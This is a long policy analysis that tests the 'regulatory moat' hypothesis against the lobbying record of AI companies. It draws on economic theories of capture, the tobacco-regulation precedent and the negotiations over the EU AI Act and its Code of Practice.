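# Do Frontier AI Companies Lobby for Rules That Keep Rivals Out? The Regulatory-Moat Hypothesis and the Lobbying Record

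## What the moat hypothesis claims and how to test it

The regulatory-moat hypothesis is the claim that leading artificial intelligence companies ask governments to regulate AI because the rules would burden their rivals more than themselves. "Moat" is investors' slang for anything that keeps competitors away from a profitable business. The companies said to benefit are usually frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and sometimes Meta). The rivals are said to be start-ups and the developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

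Critics have raised the claim against most serious attempts to write binding rules for such models, including the European Union's AI Act, California's vetoed safety bill SB 1047, the state laws that followed it, and proposals for a government agency to approve models before release. A legislator who believes the claim will treat a developer's endorsement of a safety bill as a warning sign. If the claim is false, it discredits rules that the public may need and helps companies that would prefer no rules. Some of the critics also have money at stake.

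In its strongest form, the hypothesis could be true even if every executive is honest about the danger. Safety rules require companies to write safety plans, run tests, pay auditors and answer regulators' letters, and the cost of this work varies little with company size. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford it, and a company that already does most of it pays little extra when a law requires it. Open-weight developers may find some rules impossible to follow, since nobody can monitor or withdraw a model that strangers run on their own machines. So a company that sincerely fears its own technology could still favour the safety rule that hurts its competitors most.

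It would also be well placed to get that rule. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, argues that fast innovation, concentrated resources and a wide gap in knowledge between industry and regulators make AI especially prone to regulatory capture, meaning industry influence that turns policy away from the public interest. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise ask for it, and the dominant companies supply it.

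### The economics behind the claim

The general theory dates from George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Stigler reasoned that an industry with political power would rather have limits on entry than cash, because new firms would enter to share a subsidy, whereas limits on entry keep the gains with existing firms. He therefore hypothesized that every industry or occupation with enough political power will try to control entry. He cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the US airline regulator, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since 1938.

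People who cite Stigler's article against AI companies tend to leave out its qualification that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so regulation is often lenient toward them. Under the US oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent. An incumbent that lobbies for a moat may therefore get a law that exempts the firms it hoped to burden. An essay in ProMarket also criticizes the theory's reach, listing the words "as a rule" first among the article's weaknesses. The term "regulatory capture" came later; Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used it in the article.

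Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules win public support. Yandle went to work in Washington in 1976 expecting to teach regulators some economics, and found industry representatives who feared the repeal of costly rules. The title refers to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because the laws shut down their competition for a day. In the AI version, people worried about catastrophic risk are the Baptists and the frontier developers are the bootleggers. The analogy is useful, but a bootlegger's support does not show that the Baptists are wrong about drink, and one company can hold both motives at once.

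The third source is antitrust theory. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) studied companies that harm competitors by increasing their production costs. It compared this with predatory pricing, where a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't have to sell at a loss, and it profits even if the rivals survive. Their higher costs lead them to cut output, so the firm can raise its price or take a larger share of the market at once. Ways to raise rivals' costs include advertising races, exclusive contracts, product standards and government regulation. Another example is an industry-wide wage agreement, which costs every employer money but costs a labour-intensive small firm more than a mechanised large one.

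### When a rule pays for the company that asks for it

Salop and Scheffman's model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The dominant firm sells whatever part of market demand the fringe leaves over, its "residual demand". A cost-raising strategy is sure to pay if it lifts the price at which the dominant firm can sell its existing output by more than it lifts that firm's own average cost. When the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) rises by a small amount ΔMC, the model implies that this price rises by

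Δp = ΔMC × (1 − s)η / [(1 − s)η + ε],

where s is the dominant firm's market share, η the elasticity of the fringe's supply (how strongly its output responds to price) and ε the elasticity of customers' demand. Take a leader with 60 percent of the market, η of 1 and ε of 0.5. A rule that adds $10 to rivals' cost per unit lets the leader charge about $4.44 more. If the rule adds $3 to the leader's own average cost, the leader gains; if it adds $6, the strategy fails this test. When customers will walk away at the slightest price increase, Δp falls to zero and there is nothing to gain.

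AI laws fit this formula awkwardly. Writing a safety plan does not make the next answer from a chatbot any dearer to produce, so most compliance costs are fixed and leave marginal cost alone. Fixed costs work by another route, which the model also allows: they can push some small firms out and persuade others never to enter. AI laws may also expose a developer to lawsuits and fines. The condition for a moat then becomes

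G > C + L,

where G is the extra profit from weakened or absent rivals, C the company's own cost of compliance and L the expected cost of its added liability.

Whether a law works as a moat depends largely on which companies it covers. Most proposals for frontier AI set a threshold of computing power, training cost or revenue above which the duties apply. A start-up below the threshold has no compliance costs, so it adds nothing to G, and it may even gain an advantage over the companies above the threshold. L tends to grow with a company's wealth and number of users, so it is usually largest for the leaders. A rule that exempts small developers and adds liability for large ones is close to the opposite of a moat against small developers. It could still be a moat against another large developer, if one frontier developer already meets the standard and a competitor of similar size does not.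 For the companies a law does cover, estimates of compliance costs and studies of the GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, help to estimate C and G.

### Four other explanations and what each predicts

A company that lobbies on AI law may have quite different reasons.

The simplest explanation is cost avoidance, in which companies oppose binding rules that would cost them money or expose them to liability, regardless of how those rules affect competitors. In the ceiling explanation, a company backs a mild rule because it blocks stricter ones. In the safety-motive explanation, a company means what it says and supports a rule because it believes the risks are real. In the reputation explanation, companies praise regulation in general to look responsible, then oppose the specific bills that would bind them.

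Companies' actions can at least partly distinguish these explanations. One useful distinction is between licensing and liability. Licensing requires a developer to get official permission before it trains or releases a model, which can keep newcomers out, while liability makes it pay afterwards for harm. Another is between two kinds of federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law. Floor preemption sets a national minimum and lets stricter state laws survive, while ceiling preemption overrides those stricter laws.

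| Observable point | Moat | Cost avoidance | Ceiling | Safety motive | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for specific bills | Backs bills that cost rivals more, even strict ones | Opposes any binding bill that covers it | Backs a mild bill when a stricter one threatens | Backs bills aimed at the risks it names, even at a net loss | Praises regulation, resists actual bills |
| Exemptions for small firms | Opposes or narrows them | Indifferent, unless it can qualify | Accepts them if they help the mild bill pass | Accepts them where small firms pose little risk | Welcomes them in public, spends no effort on them |
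| Licensing or liability | Licensing, with little liability | Neither | Light disclosure duties in place of both | Whichever reduces risk, including liability for itself | Vague talk of oversight, no liability |
| Private versus public positions | Presses for strict rules in private too, and hides the commercial motive | Opposes rules in private, often through trade associations | Supports the mild bill openly, works against stricter ones | Says the same in both | Supportive in public, hostile in private |
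| Preemption | A strict national rule that binds every rival | A ceiling with few or no federal duties | A ceiling tied to a mild federal law | A floor, or a ceiling only with strong federal duties | A "national framework" without details |

Some of these cells are similar. A moat-seeker and a sincere believer in the risks may both endorse a strict bill, so an endorsement alone cannot distinguish them. The row on small firms is a better test, because a company that wants to burden start-ups has to resist the exemption for them, or at least try to lower the threshold, and there will be evidence of this in letters and proposed amendments. That evidence is not conclusive either. A company may accept an exemption it dislikes because the bill would fail without it, and a company that believes small developers can build dangerous models has an honest reason to object.

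The private record matters more than speeches for the same reason. A company gives up nothing by telling a Senate committee that AI needs rules, whereas its request to delete a clause shows what it chose to use its influence on. A company can also have several motives at once, and they can change from one bill to the next. The table therefore has to be compared with each company's position on each bill, because the AI industry has no single position.

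### What counts as proof of capture

In AI policy debates, "regulatory capture" nearly always means Stigler's version, in which incumbents use strict rules to keep others out, but scholars use the term more broadly. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a case as capture only if industry influenced policymakers through identifiable channels and that influence produced a policy outcome against the public interest. By this standard, a bad law that no company influenced is a policy failure but not capture, and lobbying that leaves the public no worse off is not capture either. Capture can involve weakening a law as well as tightening it.

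The Harvard scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They define capture as a consistent or repeated turning of regulation from the public interest to the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They say anyone who alleges capture should first offer a "defeasible model of the public interest", meaning an account of what the public needs that evidence could prove wrong. The accuser should then show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's. Finally, the accuser should show that the industry meant to cause the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

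Carpenter and Moss know that few accusations meet this standard. They accept that requiring evidence of intent may cause them to miss real cases, but judge that false diagnoses are currently much more common. Showing a motive is not enough, because nearly every company has one. Showing that an industry benefited is not enough either, since it can gain from a rule by coincidence, through officials' mistakes, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. This criticism applies directly to Stigler, who recommended inferring a law's true purpose from its effects.

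Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts examples of this difficulty from the economist Sam Peltzman, who accepts much of Stigler's theory. The US requires drug makers to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but the cost drove many small banks out of the market. Neither result shows that a large company wrote the rule to hurt smaller rivals.

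The inference from intent to effect fails too, because a lobbying position is evidence only of what a company wanted or what it expected a bill to do. The company may have misjudged its own interest, legislators may have amended the text, and rivals may have adapted. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to be US attorney general, who advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would come to share the railroads' views. The letter proves only that one interested observer expected capture, though writers have quoted it for decades as proof that capture happened. Finding out what the commission did requires studying its decisions.

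Carpenter and Moss also doubt that entry barriers are the main danger today. They use the term "corrosive capture" for industry influence that makes rules weaker than the public interest would recommend. They count preemption among its tools, as when federal banking regulators overrode state mortgage laws for national banks in the 1990s and early 2000s. Companies should find it easier to unite behind weaker rules, which save all of them money, than behind barriers that help some and hurt others. In the conclusion to the same volume, Moss and Carpenter add that the old picture of incumbents building barriers has become harder to reconcile with modern regulation, especially since the rise of health, safety and environmental rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly for fear of capture, but notes that large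 technology firms have often exploited existing rules rather than sought new moats.

### What policy experts feared in early 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews about industry influence in January and February 2024 with experts who follow AI lobbying closely. The experts came from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Agenda-setting, the power to decide which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up as an important channel of industry influence in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9.

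A majority feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were sceptical. One thought companies were not yet seeking regulatory moats because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully, a reason that would no longer apply once they had. The other saw no point in a legal barrier to entry when a single training run costs a billion dollars. That argument is more durable, but it applies only to rivals at the frontier, whereas the moat hypothesis is usually about small firms that adapt somebody else's open-weight model.

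A former congressional staffer gave some support to a subtler version of the moat hypothesis, suggesting that large companies may want the law to copy their existing practices so that competitors have to spend money to catch up and they don't. Another interviewee thought some companies were sincere about public safety. Wei and colleagues report that many companies which favour regulation in public are much less supportive in private, and that trade associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI. Both findings fit the reputation and cost-avoidance explanations better than the moat hypothesis.

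Wei and colleagues conducted only seventeen interviews, chose the interviewees partly by convenience, and finished before most of the major American fights over frontier AI bills. The interviewees were informed and suspicious of AI companies, but no company insider was included to contradict them. Still, although they had good reason to suspect industry, most suspected it of something other than moat-building. Most also did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against calling it captured while the debate continues.

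### A comparison from tobacco

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco products, shows what a positive result would look like. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro and the market leader, supported the law. Its competitors did not, and Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks* reported their complaint that it would help Philip Morris solidify its position. Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, accounted for $83 million of the $155 million that the tobacco lobby had spent since 2003, according to the Washington Examiner opinion column *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'*.

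Philip Morris had fought FDA control up to the Supreme Court, but it changed its position in February 2000, a month before the court ruled in the industry's favour. *Thank You for Regulating* (2009), Kevin Barker's law review comment on a predecessor of the final bill, describes what followed. Company representatives met congressional staff and helped to write legislation. When a draft in 2000 dropped protection against damages in state lawsuits, the company's chief lobbyist told staff that it would "do everything in our power to kill this bill". Philip Morris publicly criticised two early bills while privately rallying support for them, so that it would not seem to dictate terms to Congress.

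In that case, a company that wanted a rule for its own advantage supported it more warmly in private than in public. Wei and colleagues heard that AI companies tend to be more supportive in public.

On paper, regulation gave Philip Morris an advantage over its rivals. Reynolds and Lorillard, two smaller competitors, opposed the predecessor bill, and Lorillard said it would give larger rivals a competitive advantage. Analysts expected limits on advertising to protect Marlboro because the brand was already well known. The law as passed contained something close to Stigler's control of entry. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) points out that new products need approval before sale, whereas products on the market by 15 February 2007 do not. It argues that even a perfect law would have benefited Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo and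 the company led the market.

They add that Philip Morris had motives well beyond this, and the company's internal documents support that. McDaniel and Malone studied these documents, which were released through litigation, in *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco* (2005). They found that the company wanted to repair an image that was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale, and hoped regulation would make it look legitimate and improve its position in court. Barker, drawing on the same research, reports that the company also thought regulation was inevitable and preferred to act under a Republican Congress rather than risk harsher rules from a Democratic one. That preference closely matches the ceiling explanation, and the concern about image fits much of the reputation explanation.

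By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence of intent and action is strong because it includes documents of a kind outsiders rarely see. The evidence that the law went against the public interest is weaker. Much of the public-health community backed the legislation, and Glantz and colleagues, who disliked the compromise, credit the law with many strengths, including stronger warning labels and restored local power over tobacco advertising. They object to its limits on state product standards and to industry seats on an advisory committee. The law seems to fit what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, in which special interests reduce a regulation's benefit but still leave the public better off than with no regulation.

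The effect on competition is even less certain. Barker notes that tighter advertising rules might shrink the whole cigarette market, so Philip Morris could gain market share but still lose sales. Barker also notes that an earlier legal settlement had already closed most advertising outlets, and allows that the smaller companies' fears might have been unfounded.

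## The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, was the first broad legal framework for artificial intelligence. It regulates AI mainly by use. It bans a few uses, imposes strict duties on a longer list of "high-risk" uses in areas such as hiring, education and policing, and imposes light duties or none on most other software. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme, since the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, left them out of its first proposal in April 2021. As the models improved, lawmakers had to decide whether to hold responsible the company that makes a model or the business that deploys it for something risky.

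There are defensible arguments for placing responsibility on either the deployer or the maker of a model. A deployer knows what the system is for, which the maker often cannot know in advance. But the maker chose the training data, and a small business that rents the model can do little to inspect or fix it.

The dispute is a fair test of the moat hypothesis. Duties on model makers would have applied to every European start-up that hoped to train its own model, so a leading company that wanted to keep such rivals out had a reason to support them. The company did not have to propose these duties itself, because France did so in 2022 while it chaired the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate EU laws. The European Parliament then wrote its own version, and the Parliament, Council and Commission settled the final text in closed meetings called trilogues in the second half of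 2023.

### What the American companies asked for

OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page white paper in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023) obtained the paper through freedom of information requests and published it in the TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. It asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It said the existing duties to label AI content and tell users they were dealing with a machine would be enough. It also wanted permission to update models quickly for safety reasons without a new assessment, and exceptions for minor tasks in hiring and teaching, such as drafting a job description.

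By the time TIME published the white paper, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring capitals and calling for global AI regulation. His public position did contrast with the paper, but slightly less starkly than the headline suggested. The paper opposed one strict classification, and OpenAI told TIME that it later supported separate duties for "foundation models", the term then used for large general-purpose models. Altman also criticized the Act publicly, saying in May 2023 that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, a threat he soon withdrew. Still, a Commission official who knew about OpenAI's first Brussels meeting, in June 2022, told Perrigo that the company had warned of overregulation without saying what good regulation would look like. OpenAI was more supportive of regulation in public than in private, the reverse of Philip Morris, as the reputation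 explanation predicts.

Google opposed the French proposal more flatly. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), Camille Schyns quotes a July 2022 paper in which Google told the Commission that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that some of the Act's requirements would be "difficult or impossible" for them to meet. Google complained separately that the French text shifted the burden entirely onto the makers of models. Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which chaired the Council next, that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI. It argued that nobody could comply with the high-risk rules without knowing a tool's purpose.

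Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, wanted a stricter Act. Its commentary is partisan, but it quotes the companies' own papers at length. Its *Byte by byte* (2023) includes papers from the trilogues. Google wrote in September 2023 that the rules should cover only the most capable models, and only when they were deployed for high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts and to exempt models not yet on the market. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with the same four-column layout as the negotiators' working text, and put "Meta's suggestion" in the column meant for the agreed wording. All three companies objected to disclosing the copyrighted material in their training data.

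In October 2023 the negotiators considered a top tier of duties for "very capable" models, including regular checks by outside auditors. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that the tier would cover about ten providers, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier. Microsoft instead asked, in a paper dated 13 October, that the Act focus "only on the most capable category of models".

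Microsoft was in effect asking for an exemption for small developers, the opposite of what a company would want if it hoped to build a moat by raising rivals' costs. Its wording would have exempted nearly every start-up in Europe while leaving GPT-4, the leading model of Microsoft's partner OpenAI, under the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory reads the paper as a tactical response to inside knowledge of the talks, which may be right. Microsoft may have seen that some duties were coming and tried to keep most of its own products out of them. A wish to avoid its own costs explains the request well.

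The companies' lobbying could have hurt small businesses in another way, because if model makers have no duties, whoever builds a high-risk product on a model carries all of them. In September 2022 the software trade association BSA, which Microsoft created in 1988, organised a letter against rules for general-purpose AI. The head of the European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of its members to sign, and that the alliance had advised them to refuse because the letter offered small firms no benefit. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft and Meta, did sign, and pointed out that the rules would also cover many European start-ups. Shifting costs onto small customers is a real harm, and it is odd for an advocate of small business to support it. But most of those customers do not compete with Google or OpenAI at making models,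 and the harm would come from regulating the leading companies more lightly.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety rules, compared companies' positions on legislation and found no public information on what Anthropic or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sought from the Act. Its December 2025 update still listed Anthropic's position as "N/A". This lack of information is weak evidence either way, because governments in the Council do not have to declare their meetings with lobbyists, many members of the European Parliament report theirs only voluntarily, and xAI did not exist before 2023. The Act is therefore not evidence for or against Anthropic's motives in this period.

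### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Under the moat hypothesis, regulation harms small challengers. The two most prominent in Europe were Mistral AI, a Paris company that started in April 2023 and released open-weight models, and Aleph Alpha, a German developer backed by SAP and Bosch. Like the American companies, they lobbied against duties on models, and they probably had more effect.

Mistral's three founders signed an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks. The Irish Times' *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* (2023) described their signatures as surprising. American developers had already trained their models with little apparent regard for legal protection of content, so a newcomer that respected it from the start might have gained from strict rules. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared models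 to programming languages, which nobody thinks of regulating even though people can use them to write malware. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced.

The comparison is imperfect because a model, unlike a programming language, has learned its behavior from billions of pages of text, and a deployer who finds a bias or a dangerous skill in it may be unable to remove it. Mensch's argument was still nearly the same as Microsoft's, which had asked the Commission in March 2023 to regulate the risk of applications rather than the technology itself.

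The challengers gained their influence through access to governments. Mistral met the head of the Commission's digital department when it was barely two months old and had 22 employees, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, President Macron's minister for digital affairs until 2022. That year, he had told a New York conference that "we need more regulation". Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including with Chancellor Scholz. In papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl, the company insisted that the law should regulate applications and not models, and the German government adopted that position.

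The two start-ups offered the prospect of a national champion when ministers feared that Europe would have none. Money does not explain their success. Aleph Alpha declared between €30,001 and €40,000 of lobbying spending for 2023, and about a third of one full-time employee, in the German parliament's lobbying register (Bundestag, 2025). The technology industry as a whole was spending €113 million a year on lobbying in Brussels.

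In November 2023 Germany, France and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models. Their joint paper, which Reuters described in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no sanctions. Parliament had suggested that such a code should at first bind only the major providers, which were mostly American. The three governments objected that exempting smaller European companies might make customers trust those companies less, and asked for the same rules for everyone. The most explicit request in this dispute to include small developers therefore came from the European challengers' own governments, and it concerned a code without initial penalties.

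Parliament would not accept the plan. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, reported that Axel Voss, a German conservative who had resisted stricter versions of the Act, said even self-regulation would need minimum standards for transparency and cybersecurity. The Commission offered a compromise, and after a 36-hour negotiation in December the two sides agreed on much lighter duties than Parliament had wanted. Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable", and Jonas Andrulis, who ran Aleph Alpha, said it was fine.

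Two months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that some people who had followed the negotiations told the journalist Luca Bertuzzi that lobbying by Microsoft and Google had faded towards the end because Mistral was doing it for them. It also reports that Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to investigate whether Mistral had been a front. The timing is suggestive, but Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules and had opposed them since its first months. If the suspicion were correct, a leader and a challenger would have cooperated to weaken a law that, under the moat hypothesis, should have divided them.

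### What the Act requires of general-purpose models

Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Companies have further duties if their models pose "systemic risk", meaning the models have capabilities that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. These companies must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave.

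The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission can designate a model below that line, and a company above it can argue that its model is an exception. A common approximation shows what the number means:

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the computing power used in training, N the number of parameters in the model and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 7 billion parameters, the size of Mistral's first release, would have to train on about 240 trillion tokens to reach the line, far more than anyone used for such a model. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024 with 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens of training data, comes to roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ and exceeds it. When Parliament was about to approve the Act in March 2024, Corporate Europe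 Observatory counted GPT-4 as the only model above the threshold.

Open-weight models get a partial exemption. If the licence is free and open and the parameters are public, the maker does not have to supply technical documentation or information for other businesses, but still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. Models classed as posing systemic risk get no exemption, which matters mostly to Meta, because it was giving away models large enough to fall into that class. Companies that adapt somebody else's model, the small firms that the moat hypothesis is usually about, are in a better position. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, they count as makers of a new model only if the adaptation takes more than about a third of the computing power of the original training, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

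| Request | Who made it | Result in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic high-risk status for general-purpose models | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Met |
| Exceptions for AI that only assists people in hiring or teaching | OpenAI | Largely met |
| No compulsory outside experts | Microsoft | Met for general-purpose models |
| Reporting of energy use in place of wider environmental effects | Microsoft | Largely met |
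| Lighter rules for open models | Meta | Met below the systemic-risk line |
| Duties only for the most capable models | Microsoft | Partly met: every maker has some duties, and the most capable models have more |
| No special tier for advanced models | Google | Refused |
| No disclosure about copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Refused: makers must publish a summary |
| No duty to tell users that a text chatbot is AI | Google, Microsoft | Refused |
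| Duties on applications only | Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft | Refused, although the duties on models are light |

Companies won most on the classification and on outside checks, which carried the heaviest costs. The fact that lawmakers met a request does not prove that it persuaded them. OpenAI's wishes on high-risk status overlapped with those of Google, Microsoft, several trade associations and the US government, which told the Czech presidency in September 2022 that the rules could be "in some cases impossible" to follow. Conservative members of Parliament also had their own doubts. The table does show that each request would have removed or narrowed a duty. The requests that succeeded lowered costs for challengers as well as leaders.

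The lobbying was closer to Carpenter and Moss's "corrosive" influence than to Stigler's barriers to entry. Whether it amounts to capture depends on what the public needed. Corporate Europe Observatory regrets the loss of mandatory checks on how models affect fundamental rights. Someone who thought those checks were unworkable for general-purpose models could see their removal as a correction.

### The Code of Practice

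The Act describes model makers' duties in general terms, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a Code of Practice explaining how to meet them. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, while others must satisfy the Commission's AI Office some other way.

The companies lobbied over the Code much as they had over the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that in early 2025, after the second draft came out, Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. Corporate Europe Observatory, which carried out the investigation with LobbyControl, concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting from early on. Kroet (2025)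 reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code.

The drafts did become milder in places. The second draft, of December 2024, included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that makers of the most powerful models had to assess. The third, of March 2025, moved it to a list of further risks to consider. Four risks stayed compulsory through to the final version: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. Civil-rights groups lost more from these changes than people worried about catastrophes did. The compulsory list came to resemble the risks that several frontier developers already tested for.

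The final Code appeared in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Aleph Alpha told the AI Office that it would sign the chapters on transparency and copyright but not the one on systemic risk, since it no longer built frontier models (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*).

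Large developers therefore split over the Code, but not by size, since Mistral signed and the far richer Meta refused. The systemic-risk duties complicated Meta's open-weight strategy. That may explain its refusal better than any general view of regulation, though Meta had complained about the Act's treatment of models from the beginning.

### The campaign for delay

Many European companies wanted the EU to halt the Act's whole timetable. In the days before the Code appeared, founders of dozens of start-ups, including Synthesia and Lovable, asked the EU to pause enforcement. A second letter came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of 60 European companies assembled by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst. BeBeez reported that the signatories included the founders of Mistral and of the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, along with Mercedes-Benz and Siemens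 Energy. Mistral thus asked for a pause and signed the Code in the same month. A company can oppose a deadline and still prepare for it, so a signature on the Code is weak evidence that the signatory wanted the rules.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The part on AI became Regulation 2026/1744, which the EU published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems, duties that were mostly due to start in August 2026. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover. The regulation also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or produce child sexual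 abuse material.

A January 2026 analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl called the wider omnibus largely the result of lobbying by major technology companies, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, although that sum covers far more than the AI Act. But carmakers, industrial groups and start-ups had openly asked for a delay, so the omnibus is poor evidence of what American developers in particular achieved.

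The change in the law also did less for the makers of general-purpose models than they might have hoped. Their duties had applied since August 2025, and the AI Office's power to enforce them began on schedule on 2 August 2026. The main relief was a delay for companies that build or use high-risk systems. Some of these companies are very large and many are small, and the delay saves all of them money, so it is far from a barrier to entry.

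### Could the rules still protect the leaders?

A rule that the leading companies disliked could still help them once it was in force, and this argument is most plausible for the Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published safety frameworks and were testing their models for dangerous abilities before the Code existed, so signing the safety chapter probably required little extra work. A competitor without such a programme has to build one or find another way to convince the AI Office that it complies. On this reading, the leaders resisted strict duties until the standard resembled their own practice, then accepted it and left competitors to meet it. A former congressional staffer described much the same strategy to Wei and colleagues in early 2024.

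The safety chapter, however, applies only to models with systemic risk, so it cannot burden a start-up that trains a small model. Aleph Alpha left it out. The rivals it could burden are other large developers, and their behaviour does not suggest that it keeps them out. xAI, a late entrant, accepted the safety chapter and declined the two on transparency and copyright. Mistral signed all three chapters. Google had threatened not to sign, although it already met the standard and should have welcomed it. The regulatory-moat argument would be much stronger if a signatory had asked the Commission to make the Code compulsory or to lower the computing threshold. None of the company papers quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's account of the Act contains such a request, which the group would have had a strong incentive to publish.

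The remaining concern is the fixed cost of the duties that apply to everyone. Mensch told a French parliamentary inquiry that "regulation favours the big players", as Paperjam's *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch* reports. By then Mistral had 1,000 employees, a valuation of €12 billion and five people working on compliance with the AI Act, the GDPR, other data rules and copyright. Those five were 0.5 percent of its workforce, but would have been nearly a quarter of the 22 people it employed when it was lobbying against the Act. The comparison supports Mensch's point, in which he has an obvious interest, but it overstates the effect of the AI Act alone, since the team handles several laws and a tiny company would not need five specialists. Verfassungsblog (2023) put the expected compliance cost for models below the level of GPT-4 at about 1 percent of the cost of developing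 them. According to Bertuzzi (2025), Mensch said in March 2025 that the Act was "in a workable state" and that regulation was not Europe's biggest problem.

Capital has so far been a much higher barrier than the Act. Aleph Alpha gave up on building large language models in September 2024, almost a year before any of the Act's duties on models applied. Fortune (2025) described the company as a casualty of a race in which OpenAI and xAI were raising about $6 billion at a time, ten times Mistral's latest round.

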